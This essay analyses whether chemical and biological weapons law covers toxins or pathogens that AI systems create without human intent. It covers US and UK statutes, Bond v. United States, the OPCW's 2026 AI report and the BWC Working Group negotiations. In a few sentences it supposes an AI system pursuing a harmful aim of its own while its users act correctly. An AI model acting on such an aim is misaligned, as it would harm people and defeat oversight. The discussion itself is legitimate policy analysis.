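Some American offences have no purpose test. Under the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly possesses a "select agent", meaning one on an official list, without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years. The rule on smallpox is stricter, with a sentence of at least 25 years for anyone who knowingly makes or possesses the virus without the health secretary's authority. The law defines the virus to include derivatives that contain more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence, so it could cover a close variant designed by an AI system even if that variant was not on any list.

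For chemicals, section 229 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited activities*, forbids anyone to "knowingly" develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon. The Code's *Definitions* (1999) closely follows the treaty's definition of a weapon, so an excessive stock of a chemical counts as a weapon even if its owner means well. The statute does not specify who has to prove the purpose. Since the exception for permitted purposes is part of the definition of a weapon, the prosecution probably has to disprove such a purpose, at least once the accused has pointed to one.

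### The British offences

Britain uses the justification reading for biological weapons and something close to the intention reading for chemical weapons. Section 1 of the *Biological Weapons Act 1974* copies the treaty almost word for word. No person may develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain an agent of a type and in a quantity that has "no justification" for peaceful purposes. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

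This section does not mention knowledge or intention. By contrast, the offence of transferring agents, which Parliament added in 2001, applies only if the supplier "knows or has reason to believe" that someone is likely to keep or use the agent for a purpose that is not peaceful. A court would probably hesitate to infer from this difference that the main offence needs no guilty mind, because the penalty is life imprisonment and English judges presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind even if the statute does not mention one. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), for example, the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a landlady whose tenants had smoked cannabis without her knowledge.

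Under the UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, as under the treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon by default. It is exempt if the person who makes or keeps it does so "with the intention that the object will be used only for permitted purposes". The treaty also requires the type and quantity to fit the purpose, whereas the Act treats them only as evidence that the court must consider when deciding what the accused intended. A factory manager who keeps far more of a poison than a lawful process needs, but sincerely intends to use it only for that process, has a chemical weapon under the treaty but not under British law. The difference will seldom matter, because few juries would believe that the manager intended only lawful use.

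The Act also gives a defence to people accused of using, possessing or transferring a chemical weapon. They must prove either that they did not know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the object was a chemical weapon, or that they reported it as soon as they reasonably could. The defence does not cover developing or producing a weapon. The wording of the offence was still unchanged in August 2026, according to the official text of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*.

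| Offence | What the accused must know or intend | Who must prove the purpose | Is an unjustified type or quantity enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 175(a), biological | Must act knowingly, for a purpose that is not peaceful | Prosecution | No, but it is evidence |
| US, section 175(b), biological | Must knowingly possess the agent | Prosecution | Yes |
| US, section 229, chemical | Must act knowingly | Probably the prosecution | Yes, on the wording |
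| UK, 1974 Act, biological | Not stated, but courts would probably require knowledge of the agent | Probably the prosecution | Yes |
| UK, 1996 Act, chemical | Must lack the intention that all use will be for permitted purposes | Probably the prosecution, but the accused must prove ignorance | No, but it is evidence |

In Britain, government employees, including scientists, are liable under the 1996 Act like anyone else. Sims recounts that supporters of this clause wanted to ensure that nobody could use government service as an excuse. The Crown itself cannot commit a crime under the Act, but a court can declare its conduct unlawful.

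### Bond v. United States

The best-known prosecution under the American chemical weapons statute was that of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. In 2006 Bond learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought a second chemical online. Both can kill in high enough doses. On at least 24 occasions she spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes could easily see the chemicals and avoided them all but once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors installed cameras and caught Bond.

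Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon and with stealing mail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), she pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence. In June 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to overturn the appeals court's judgment, but for different reasons.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Bond v. United States* on federalism. The states normally prosecute local crimes, so the Court expects a clear indication from Congress before it reads a federal law as taking over their prosecution. Roberts found none in section 229. He considered its definition of a chemical weapon improbably broad and its penalties severe, while the treaty behind it was about war and terrorism. Taken literally, he wrote, the statute would make a parent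 who considers poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar a federal criminal. He reasoned that nobody would ordinarily describe what Bond did as using a chemical weapon, and that Pennsylvania could prosecute her for assault.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but only because he thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish her under this statute. He thought the text clearly covered her conduct. Her chemicals could cause death or harm, so they were toxic chemicals, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose, so they were chemical weapons. A court must follow a statute's definition of a term, he argued, however odd the result. He accused the majority of reasoning backwards from consequences it disliked. In a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*, he mocked the majority's new "judge-empowering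 principle" and what future courts could do with it.

Scalia reads the text more accurately. The definition relies on purpose to exclude ordinary uses, so vinegar in a salad is not a weapon, and the goldfish example is strange only because the parent wants to poison something. Roberts asked whether an ordinary person would associate these chemicals with chemical warfare, which put back a requirement that the treaty's drafters had left out. He also observed that they were little like the deadly toxins on the treaty's schedules, which comes close to treating the schedules as a guide to what is banned.

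This test is awkward to apply to a compound that an AI system has just invented, because ordinary people don't associate the compound with anything. But Roberts said that even Bond's chemicals might be weapons if somebody used them to poison a city's water supply, and he distinguished her case from prosecutions over extremely dangerous substances that could harm many people. A new nerve agent would therefore probably still count as a chemical weapon. The ruling is limited to the American statute, since the majority expressly declined to interpret the treaty.

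The United States may still be meeting its treaty obligations in cases like Bond's, because state assault laws cover such attacks. Those laws are less useful when someone keeps a dangerous poison but has not attacked anyone.

### A toxin that nobody knew about

Suppose a private drug company runs the painkiller search with an AI system it rents from a developer, and the search yields half a kilogram of lethal toxin that no one notices for two weeks.

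An American court would be unlikely to convict anyone for what happened in those two weeks. Sections 175 and 229 both require a person to act knowingly, and nobody knew that the toxin existed. A company generally answers for crimes that its employees commit on its behalf, but here no employee has committed one. The result could be different if the laboratory's director strongly suspected what was happening and told her staff not to look, because American courts treat such deliberate blindness, though not mere carelessness, as knowledge.

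The AI system itself is not a plausible defendant. A prosecutor could try to argue that software is an "other entity located in the United States", the last item in the definition of a "person" who can commit the chemical offence. But a court cannot imprison a program, and every other item in the definition is a human being or an organisation.

British law is harder on the company. The 1974 Act covers anyone who "produces" an unjustified toxin, so the company's main protection is the presumption that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. Under the 1996 Act, the director could argue that the toxin was not a weapon because she intended everything in the laboratory for painkiller research, though the quantity, half a kilogram, would count against her. If that argument failed and prosecutors charged her with possession, she would have to prove that she had no reason to suspect that the toxin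 was a weapon, and an unread toxicity alert in her inbox could defeat that defence.

She could not use that defence if she were charged with production, perhaps because Parliament assumed that nobody produces a chemical weapon without knowing it. The Act preserves any other defence open to her, so she could still appeal to the general presumption, but the text does not clearly settle the question.

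The developer faces less legal risk than the company. It did not make or possess the toxin, so prosecutors would have to show that it helped somebody else commit a crime. The American offences of assisting also require knowledge. A developer could be guilty if it learned that a customer was using its system to make nerve gas and continued to serve him. The customer could also be guilty, even if he had never seen the structure of the poison he ordered.

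Once the company's staff discover the toxin, most of these uncertainties disappear. If they keep it but have no use for it, they knowingly possess an unjustified quantity, which is the offence in section 175(b). They also need a lawful way to deal with it. Section 229 exempts an "otherwise nonculpable person" who tries to destroy or seize a chemical weapon in an emergency, and in Britain promptly reporting the weapon to the government or the police is a defence to possessing it.

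### Recklessness, negligence and licences

Lawmakers could fill the gap before discovery by requiring less than knowledge, such as recklessness, which roughly means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Under Ireland's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (Law Reform Commission, 2011), a person who possesses or transfers an agent can be guilty if he is reckless about whether someone made it, or means to use it, for a "hostile purpose". For developing or producing an agent, the same part of the Act requires knowledge and a hostile purpose. The recklessness rule would add little in the painkiller case, where the director may have been reckless about poison but no person had a hostile purpose. If the AI system had a harmful aim of its own, an Irish court would have to decide whether that aim was a hostile purpose.

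Both British Acts already make directors and managers guilty of an offence that their company commits because of their neglect, and they face the same penalty. The company must itself have committed the offence, so a careless director is not guilty if the company had no guilty mind. The rule matters most for possession under the 1996 Act, where a company cannot plead ignorance if it had reason to suspect that it held a chemical weapon. A manager who never arranged for anyone to read the laboratory's results could then be guilty too.

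Licensing offences let prosecutors avoid most arguments about purpose. In Britain, under the 1996 Act as originally passed, a company needs a licence to make or keep a Schedule 1 chemical even for a permitted purpose, and can be fined if it has none. Under New Zealand's stricter *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996*, anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" produces a Schedule 1 chemical without official consent can go to prison for up to a year. A director who knew that her AI system might make a Schedule 1 chemical, and let it run anyway, could be guilty even if she had no hostile purpose.

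These offences depend on lists, as does the American registration rule, and an AI system may make something that is on none of them. A government could instead license automated laboratories and make it an offence to run one without a licence or to breach the licence's conditions, such as a limit on what the machines may make without a person's approval. Prosecutors would then not have to prove what anyone knew about a particular toxin.

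California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, deals with developers more directly. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will give expert help with a chemical or biological weapon, or will do something without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or assault if a human did it. A developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act does not make it a crime to produce a poison.

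Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the British government can destroy a suspected chemical weapon without a conviction. Officials who reasonably believe that an object is a chemical weapon can remove it with the occupier's consent or a warrant. Its owners then have six months to object, after which the minister can have it destroyed and charge the cost to whoever had it, even if that person committed no crime.

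## What the chemical weapons organisation has said about AI

If an AI system in a government laboratory made an unlisted poison, the OPCW would have to deal with the state, even if the police dealt with the people involved. In March 2026 a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers published a 120-page report on AI. The report covers design software, automated laboratories and the OPCW's own use of AI, but it does not address whether the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a chemical that no person intended to make.

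### From big data to a working group

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, surveys new science and technology before each Review Conference. According to the OPCW's 2026 report, the board's 2018 survey had a section on big data, informatics and AI, but the board recommended only that it and the secretariat keep assessing these fields.

In March 2022 Urbina and his colleagues published their study of predicted poisons, and in June the board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. In its next survey, in February 2023, the board advised the OPCW to "closely monitor" AI-assisted chemistry and consider its opportunities as well as its risks. Fernando Arias, then the director-general, replied that the spread of AI had been particularly striking.

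Work on AI picked up in 2024. On 22 and 23 April Arias met ten outside experts to learn what AI could do and where it was heading. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a civil society group, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. According to the OPCW (2025), Arias told the executive council in July that he would set up a temporary working group, as the board had recommended. In October Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat for 190 participants from 46 member states. Its official topic was AI's role in "advancing the implementation" of the convention. The participants discussed risks, but in a later note the OPCW (2025) also stresses how developing countries could share the benefits.

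The working group ran throughout 2025 and had 15 members from 14 member states. Three belonged to the board, and the other 12 came from universities, companies and the armed forces, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*. One member worked for Google DeepMind and another for Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical syntheses. The group met twice in the Netherlands and once in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations.

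### What the group found

Much of the OPCW report concerns retrosynthesis software, which starts from the molecule a chemist wants to make and works backwards to simpler ingredients. Some vendors check who their customers are, but others do little or no checking. Some services are also "black boxes", where a customer submits a structure or goal and receives an answer without seeing the model or data behind it.

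Other software predicts how a molecule will behave. The group cites a 2018 study of 190,000 chemicals in which software predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test with an average balanced accuracy of 87 per cent. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to toxic and harmless chemicals. Repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81 per cent of the time. Software may do worse on a compound unlike those it was trained on.

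These predictions matter for the legal question, although the group did not make the connection. An institute that lets an AI system choose compounds could have software estimate their toxicity before robots make anything. If it skipped this step, or ignored a warning from the software, it would have more trouble arguing that it could not have known it held a poison. A reliable prediction would shorten the time a laboratory has a dangerous compound without knowing that it is dangerous.

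The group wants more attention to controls inside the software, such as checking users' identities and logging the experiments they request, because purchase records may reveal less when a customer works through a remote laboratory. It also cites a SIPRI paper on cloud laboratories. Their business can involve transfers of know-how as well as materials, so export officials would have to watch both.

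The report has one paragraph on autonomous AI systems that pursue broad goals. The group wrote that these systems can find solutions "with minimal hands-on guidance", and presented this largely as a way to save researchers' time. It also warned that running experiments remotely and autonomously, with less reliance on human skill, may challenge traditional approaches to compliance with the convention. It did not discuss what would follow if such a system selected and made a toxic compound that nobody had requested.

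### The sixteen recommendations

The group sorted its recommendations into five areas.

| Area | Numbers | What the group recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1–2 | Keep following AI in general and automated laboratories in particular |
| Outreach | 3–6 | Work with AI safety bodies; keep a list of software vendors; form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; draw up indicators of misuse |
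| Verification | 7–9 | Use AI to process declarations; look for other inspection tasks it could help with; test it for detecting chemicals |
| Staff and training | 10–14 | Hire AI specialists; train staff in virtual environments; simulate chemical plants and accidents; build a secure chatbot; map the chemicals around known warfare agents |
| Help for member states | 15–16 | Offer training on AI and its misuse; pair states that have advanced AI skills with states that do not |

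Half of these, numbers 7 to 14, concern AI that the secretariat itself would use. The case for processing declarations with AI is strong. About 90 states submit them, in six languages, and nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, including handwriting. The longest declarations run to more than 2,000 pages, and staff have to enter data from the non-standard ones by hand. Software could make the figures searchable and show where one state's declared exports do not match another's imports. Meyle and Wilson found such mismatches to be common.

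The group insisted that human experts keep the final decision whenever the OPCW uses AI. It set no such rule for laboratories that make chemicals, though it cited a review that called for "clear human accountability" there. If a person had to approve each new compound before a robot made it, inspectors could at least ask that person about its purpose.

In Recommendation 6, the group called for a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise the misuse of AI. It suggested four: getting or making toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive queries, and rapid prototyping of new precursors or intermediates (the compounds formed partway through a synthesis). The secretariat could hold workshops with national experts to develop the list, which the group thought should be updated as AI changes.

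The first and last signs are more closely related to the purpose test than the recommendation suggests. In the body of the report, the group refers to design requests "without legitimate purpose" and to new precursors "lacking clear commercial or research justification". An official applying these tests would look for a peaceful reason and become suspicious if there was none, as under the justification reading. The official could therefore flag an AI system that was making a useless poison by mistake. But the group left the words about justification out of the last sign in its recommendation. Read literally, "rapid prototyping" of new intermediates would make almost any busy drug company look suspicious.

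Anonymous access is a sign that a user has something to hide. Checking for it would be little help in detecting a state institute that logs in under its own name, requests a painkiller design and receives the design of a poison.

Recommendation 4 is to keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The secretariat would tell vendors about the convention and encourage them to check users, block dangerous requests and test their models for hazardous abilities before releasing them. Inclusion on the list would not mean that the OPCW endorsed a product.

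This would be a cheap way to reach companies that may never have heard of the convention. But the OPCW could only ask for their cooperation. Also, once somebody has downloaded an open-source tool, the vendor can no longer check who is using it or block a request.

Recommendation 14 is that the secretariat itself use AI to explore unlisted chemicals similar to known warfare agents, and to look for ways of making those agents from ingredients outside the schedules. This would reveal gaps in the inspection system. The group also wants predictions of how toxic, stable and detectable the chemicals would be.

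One benefit would be better detection. Instruments identify a chemical by comparing its spectrum, a kind of fingerprint, with a library of known ones, so a new compound may have no match. AI models can predict the spectra of chemicals nobody has made, and adding these to the library might let investigators recognise a new poison the first time somebody used it. The group also hopes to learn more about the Novichoks and carbamates that member states added to Schedule 1, because there is little public information about them.

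The drawback is that the OPCW would hold a file of promising poisons and ways to make them. Arias told the executive council in March 2026 that staff had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign since its previous session (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The OPCW keeps sensitive data on computers with no outside connection, which would protect the file from most such attacks but not from a disloyal employee. The recommendation is only to "explore" these tools, and it would be sensible to decide who may see the results before producing any.

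### No mandate over AI, and misuse without intent

The OPCW report never uses the phrase "general purpose criterion". It describes the chemicals that AI might help to design and how inspectors might find them, but not what makes one of those chemicals a weapon. It leaves this out because none of the questions Arias gave the group concerned the definition of a chemical weapon. He had asked it to review six technical areas and to consider matters such as warning signs, useful tools and existing safeguards. Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describe the analysis as purely scientific and technical, with political considerations left to the director-general and member states. The group's silence is therefore not evidence that it thought unintended chemicals were lawful.

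Two passages are still relevant to the question. In the first, which discusses international efforts to regulate AI, the group states that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI". It adds that the OPCW should do more than watch these efforts and could, for example, contribute to certification standards that help prevent misuse in chemistry.

The passage limits only the OPCW's authority over software. The OPCW cannot license a model or order a company to screen its users, but if a model's output is used to make a poison, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to that poison as it would to any other. The lack of a mandate matters most at the design stage, before there is a chemical to inspect. Governments would have to make any binding rules for AI developers at that stage.

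In the second passage, the group writes that misuse "may be intentional, by a nefarious actor, or unintentional". Unintentional misuse can come from mistakes, ignorance of the rules or a lack of expertise. Elsewhere the group adds another cause, too much trust in automated results, and states that unintentional uses of AI can also "undermine the Convention".

This passage gives only weak support to the justification reading. On the intention reading, a poison made by mistake is not a weapon, so it is less obvious how making it could undermine a treaty against weapons. But a chemist might follow a program's suggestion, make more than 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without recognising it, and fail to declare it. That would undermine the inspection system even if the chemical were not a weapon. The group also never defined "misuse", and it was writing as a body of scientists, so the passage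 carries little legal weight.

All the causes that the group lists are also human errors, in which a person misunderstands the software, knows too little chemistry or trusts the results too much. The group does not list an AI system that pursues a harmful aim of its own while its users do everything right.

### A poison from painkiller research

Arias came closer to the legal question in the same March speech, though he was discussing the murder of Alexei Navalny rather than AI. Navalny had survived a nerve agent attack in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Russia has denied responsibility for his death.

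Arias replied to the five governments on 2 March. He wrote that using a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity makes it a chemical weapon, "regardless of its origin or method of production". It did not matter whether the epibatidine came from a frog or a laboratory. By the same reasoning, a poison used to kill would be a chemical weapon even if an AI system had designed it instead of a chemist.

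Arias also told the council that chemists had synthesised epibatidine since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers. They gave up because the risk of an overdose was too high and the compound was too toxic; he said it was more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Human chemists have therefore already done what the hypothetical AI system does, looking for a painkiller and finding a poison. Their research was lawful if the purpose of the activity counts, though somebody else could still turn the same compound into a weapon by choosing it for a murder.

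But Arias's statement covers only the use of a chemical to kill or harm. It does not settle the status of a poison left in a laboratory after the painkiller project has ended, or of one that a machine made before anyone had plans for it.

### The first reactions from governments

Before the report was published, governments had mostly spoken about AI in general terms. At the conference of member states in November 2025, the Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) described AI's "dual nature" as a tool for peaceful chemistry and verification and a source of risk. The report was published on 3 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, and the executive council met a week later. Arias called the report a basis for further discussion and reminded the council that the board still had to formally adopt it and that he then had to endorse it.

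In the *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) welcomed the report and called for experts to monitor AI continuously. He wanted all member states to take part, with input from outside experts and civil society, and offered to consider more funding. Ukraine (2026) supported the EU's statement and commended the working group. The *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (2026) also welcomed a new AI adviser post at the OPCW. Germany hoped AI could search the secretariat's data and open sources for patterns that people would miss.

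India (2026) was more cautious. It only took note of the recommendations, and asked member states to consult on whether the recommendations were practical. It wanted any AI used in the secretariat to preserve human oversight, protect data and meet existing verification standards. It also wanted member states to examine the cost and the effect on the secretariat's structure and priorities, and to hold a wider discussion of the proposals on AI ethics in the OPCW's education work.

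India's question about cost was fair. In his speech, Arias described severe financial constraints and said that late payments by member states had forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserve the year before. He warned that rising costs, along with insecurity and restrictions in some countries, might prevent it from carrying out all 210 industry inspections planned for 2026. The OPCW would have to weigh spending on new AI staff and virtual training against those inspections, though automated processing of declarations might eventually free some staff time.

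China (2026) also wanted open and inclusive discussion, and emphasised training. It had held a first AI workshop with the OPCW in Shanghai in 2025, attended by nearly 40 people from 28 countries, and planned a second in Hangzhou in 2026. These governments differed over how quickly the secretariat should adopt AI and how closely member states should supervise it, rather than over the scope of the ban. Neither India nor the EU raised the possibility of a toxic chemical that nobody intended.

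The board was due to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Its approval would make the working group's findings the board's official advice but would not change the treaty's meaning. Only member states can agree on an interpretation, as they did by vote in the 2021 decision on spraying anaesthetics. A government that wanted a similar understanding about chemicals made without human intent would have to propose one.

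## What member states of the Biological Weapons Convention have said about AI

The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific board like the OPCW's that could write a report on AI. Its Implementation Support Unit has four full-time posts, one of them temporary, and the whole convention runs on roughly $2 million a year. Its member states have spent four years negotiating how to create a scientific body, and most of what they have said about AI comes from those talks.

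### Why the convention has no inspectors

Governments have tried before to add inspections. In September 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX reported on 21 ways to check compliance, some on site and some from a distance. Member states then set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol, but the talks ended in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who attended the final talks, recalled that states still disagreed about many fundamental issues in the text.

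According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a collection of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, nobody has thoroughly examined the scientific side of verifying the convention since the VEREX study finished. VEREX is now 33 years old, so it could not consider AI-designed pathogens or laboratories that run without people.

The International Science Council (2025) points out that member states have relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations for advice on new science. The Review Conferences also look at science, but only briefly and about every five years.

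### The Working Group

The 2022 Review Conference dropped its review of the treaty's articles but set up a Working Group open to all member states. The group has seven topics: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, verification, national implementation, help for states under biological attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. The conference also asked for recommendations on two permanent bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The group has to report to the next Review Conference, in 2027.

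The group decides by consensus, so any of the 189 member states can block its report. In December 2024 many delegations wanted a special conference to adopt the two mechanisms early, but Russia blocked the plan with an interpretation of the group's mandate that most others did not share. Iran has insisted on equal treatment for every part of the mandate. The United States has sometimes held out alone, for instance over whether the choice of scientists should reflect geography and gender.

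The two mechanisms are also now linked, and neither is likely to pass without the other. Article X of the convention gives member states a right to share in equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses, and importing and exporting countries have argued for decades about how far this right limits sanctions and export controls. A dispute over who may pay into an assistance fund can therefore delay the creation of a scientific committee that hardly any state opposes.

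Even so, delegates had formally accepted about half of the group's draft report by the end of the December 2025 session, according to CBW Events (2025). By August 2026 they had accepted 93.5 per cent, either formally or in informal talks. These figures overstate how close the group is to success, because no government has to stand by what it accepted unless delegates later accept the whole report. The remaining paragraphs are also among the most disputed.

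### AI in the sessions of 2025 and 2026

When delegates discussed science in August 2025, some warned against naming particular technologies in the report. They wanted "technology-agnostic" wording that would not go out of date. CBW Events adds that many analysts think the convention covers so much because its definitions name no technology. This is a good argument about Article I, whose negotiators refused a closed list of agents for the same reason. It is less persuasive for the group's recommendations, which are partly a plan of work. If the plan names no technology, delegates at every later meeting can argue about whether to discuss AI.

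In December 2025 Iran said that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and fall outside the biological one. This position could matter for toxins designed by AI. If OPCW member states reasoned the same way about chemistry with a biological aspect, the members of each treaty could leave the same invention, such as a poisonous protein with no natural model, to the other. Iran's view is hard to reconcile with Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers toxins however people make them, since every toxin is a chemical. But Iran raised it in a discussion of converging sciences, not of Article I, and other delegations have not adopted it.

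AI came up most directly in August 2026, in the opening remarks of Meyer, who now chairs the BWC Working Group. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he mentioned recent reports that AI had designed viruses unknown in nature. He said the combination of AI and biology "is creating new security challenges" as well as opportunities for science and medicine. He warned that a gap might open between what the technology can do and governments' ability to understand how to govern it and prevent its misuse, and told delegates that their work mattered because of the need to close that gap.

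Meyer was probably referring to the Stanford phages, which were in the news that month. These phages infect only bacteria, so they are evidence of how fast the science is moving, not of a new weapon. Meyer was speaking as chair, so his remarks do not commit any government.

The delegates then turned to text they had already accepted informally, and one objected to the first paragraph. Meyer closed the meeting early, telling delegates to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that its author nearly used the headline "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop" after a similar session in February.

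Governments have recently written little about science for the group. In August 2023 they submitted many working papers on it, and delegates most often cited those from the United States, Britain and Iran. Two years later the only one was Russia's, about principles for the science mechanism. By the opening day in August 2026, the group had received only one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

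### The proposed science mechanism

The science mechanism would have two levels. All member states could send experts to a Review Group, while a Reporting Committee would have up to 25 members, chosen for their expertise and not as representatives of governments. Temporary working groups could study single subjects, as the OPCW's group did with AI. Member states have agreed to pay for the committee's experts out of their regular contributions, which makes the experts less dependent on their own governments or on donors.

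The mechanism would assess scientific developments and advise member states. It could report that AI systems had become able to design working pathogens, but it could not inspect a laboratory or rule that a particular pathogen was a weapon.

Much of the argument has been about whether the scientists must agree on every report. Some governments wanted them to, though many of these governments accepted that a report could instead set out the different views. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a discussion in which speakers recommended recording dissent openly, which they thought was often more useful than removing the disagreements from the text. That seems right for AI, where biologists disagree even about how important the Stanford phages are. A report that everyone had to accept might contain little more than the observation that AI brings both risks and benefits.

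In August 2026 delegates agreed that the mechanism's Review Group would report to member states every year, and that the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. This is an improvement on the present system, although AI can still change a lot between annual reports.

Choosing the subjects is harder. Under the draft, the Review Conference would set "broad themes" for the mechanism, and some delegations want the text to require consensus for this. If it did, one government could keep AI off the list for five years. A temporary working group might get around this, but in February delegates disagreed about whether the annual meeting of member states could create one or only a Review Conference could. The draft also let the mechanism's chair propose a group in writing. This would be faster, but the group would go ahead only if no state objected.

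Delegates also disagreed about how long the mechanism should last. Some wanted it to continue until a Review Conference closed it, and others wanted it to require renewal at each conference. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Meyer read out a draft paragraph in August under which the conference would "decide on the renewal of its mandate". If renewal needed consensus, a government that disliked the scientists' findings could end the mechanism by blocking it.

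Experts outside the negotiations have suggested making AI the proposed mechanism's first subject. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), Cassidy Nelson argues that member states should choose AI and the life sciences when they create the mechanism, because developers update AI models within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. Otherwise, she warns, the mechanism could spend another year waiting for a subject. Her proposal would also prevent a later veto over the first subject, but it gives delegates one more thing to agree on before they can create the mechanism.

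Nelson also wants voluntary codes of conduct for scientists to cover people who build AI models for biology, since many of them have no biosecurity training. This would take few resources, but member states have struggled to agree on existing codes. An earlier draft endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code for scientists. In August 2026 the United States, which had supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022, proposed deleting the reference. Iran wanted to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

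A second panelist, Geoffrey Otim, proposes going further, with a shared safety framework for AI tools that design biological material. It would harmonise safety filters, rules on who may use the riskier tools, and expectations for audits. It would also help poorer countries get access to protected versions of the tools. Such a framework could reduce the number of dangerous designs, whether accidental or deliberate. But the convention has no body that could audit developers, so national authorities would have to do it.

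### The trial meeting in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, worked with the US National Academies to run a trial of a scientific advisory body for the convention, with AI as its subject, to show governments how such a body might work. After an online meeting in November 2023, 38 technical experts from 32 countries met in Trieste in February 2024. They discussed what AI might mean for biosecurity and for international cooperation under the convention. The organisers wrote up the results as if a science adviser to the convention were reporting to member states.

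The experts called for continuous review of AI trends, especially those that affect biology, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. This is sensible advice, but it is also what people testing a permanent review body would be expected to say. The exercise is better evidence that such a body could work. Its organisers brought together experts from many countries and produced a report on AI within months, while member states were still negotiating over who should sit on the real committee. But the organisers did not need governments to approve the experts, the subject or the text, and the real negotiations have been slow on these points.

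### President Trump's proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would work on controlling biological weapons by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the inspection protocol in 2001. Guthrie (2025) observed that outsiders could not tell where the idea had come from, but took it as a sign that verification was getting more political attention.

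He also raised two doubts. If governments shared the system, its developers might train it on secret national information, which could then leak. And in most cases nobody can see how an AI system reached its answer, so a government accused on the basis of that answer would have little reason to accept it.

The second doubt is more serious for this treaty than for one that bans a fixed list of items, because under Article I an inspector has to decide whether a peaceful purpose justifies a particular stock. AI could help find evidence, for instance by searching trade data for surpluses like Iraq's growth media. But a system that flagged Iraq as suspicious without giving reasons that other governments could check would not have disproved Iraq's explanation for its purchases.

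Little seems to have come of the proposal in the Working Group. The draft report of 1 October 2025, issued shortly after the speech, has a long section on verification that does not mention AI. The daily reports on the sessions of February and August 2026 do not record the American delegation pursuing the proposal, though they record it questioning references to "legally-binding" measures and trying to limit the scope of verification.

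Nelson has suggested testing the idea with a digital exercise in which AI searches public sources and trade data for simulated violations. The draft encourages states to hold practice exercises in verification, which in the past meant mock inspections of real sites. A digital exercise would cost less, and because the organisers would know the right answers, they could measure how often the software was wrong. Some delegations would probably object, since several expressed concern in August 2025 about using open sources in verification at all.

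For now, member states agree only that they should hold more talks. The draft would create another working group, on compliance and verification, which would report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032. According to an initial estimate, its meetings would cost about $600,000 a year, nearly a third of the convention's present budget, not including any inspections.

### Agents without a hostile purpose

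No delegation appears to have asked whether the convention covers an agent that an AI system makes when no person has a hostile purpose. CBW Events records no such question in its accounts of the 2025 and 2026 sessions, but these are summaries, and delegates did much of their negotiating in private. It also notes that diplomats rarely mention the general purpose criterion directly.

Its own explanation of the criterion, in a background note for the February session, follows the justification reading and adds that the ban covers undiscovered pathogens and toxins. This is an analyst's view, not a statement by member states, but it was written for the delegates negotiating the report.

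The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) makes recommendations on the seven topics that refer to "emerging and converging technologies" but do not name AI. One paragraph asks states to develop national measures against the "possible intentional misuse of biology" arising from these technologies. The recommendations do not restate or interpret the scope of Article I.

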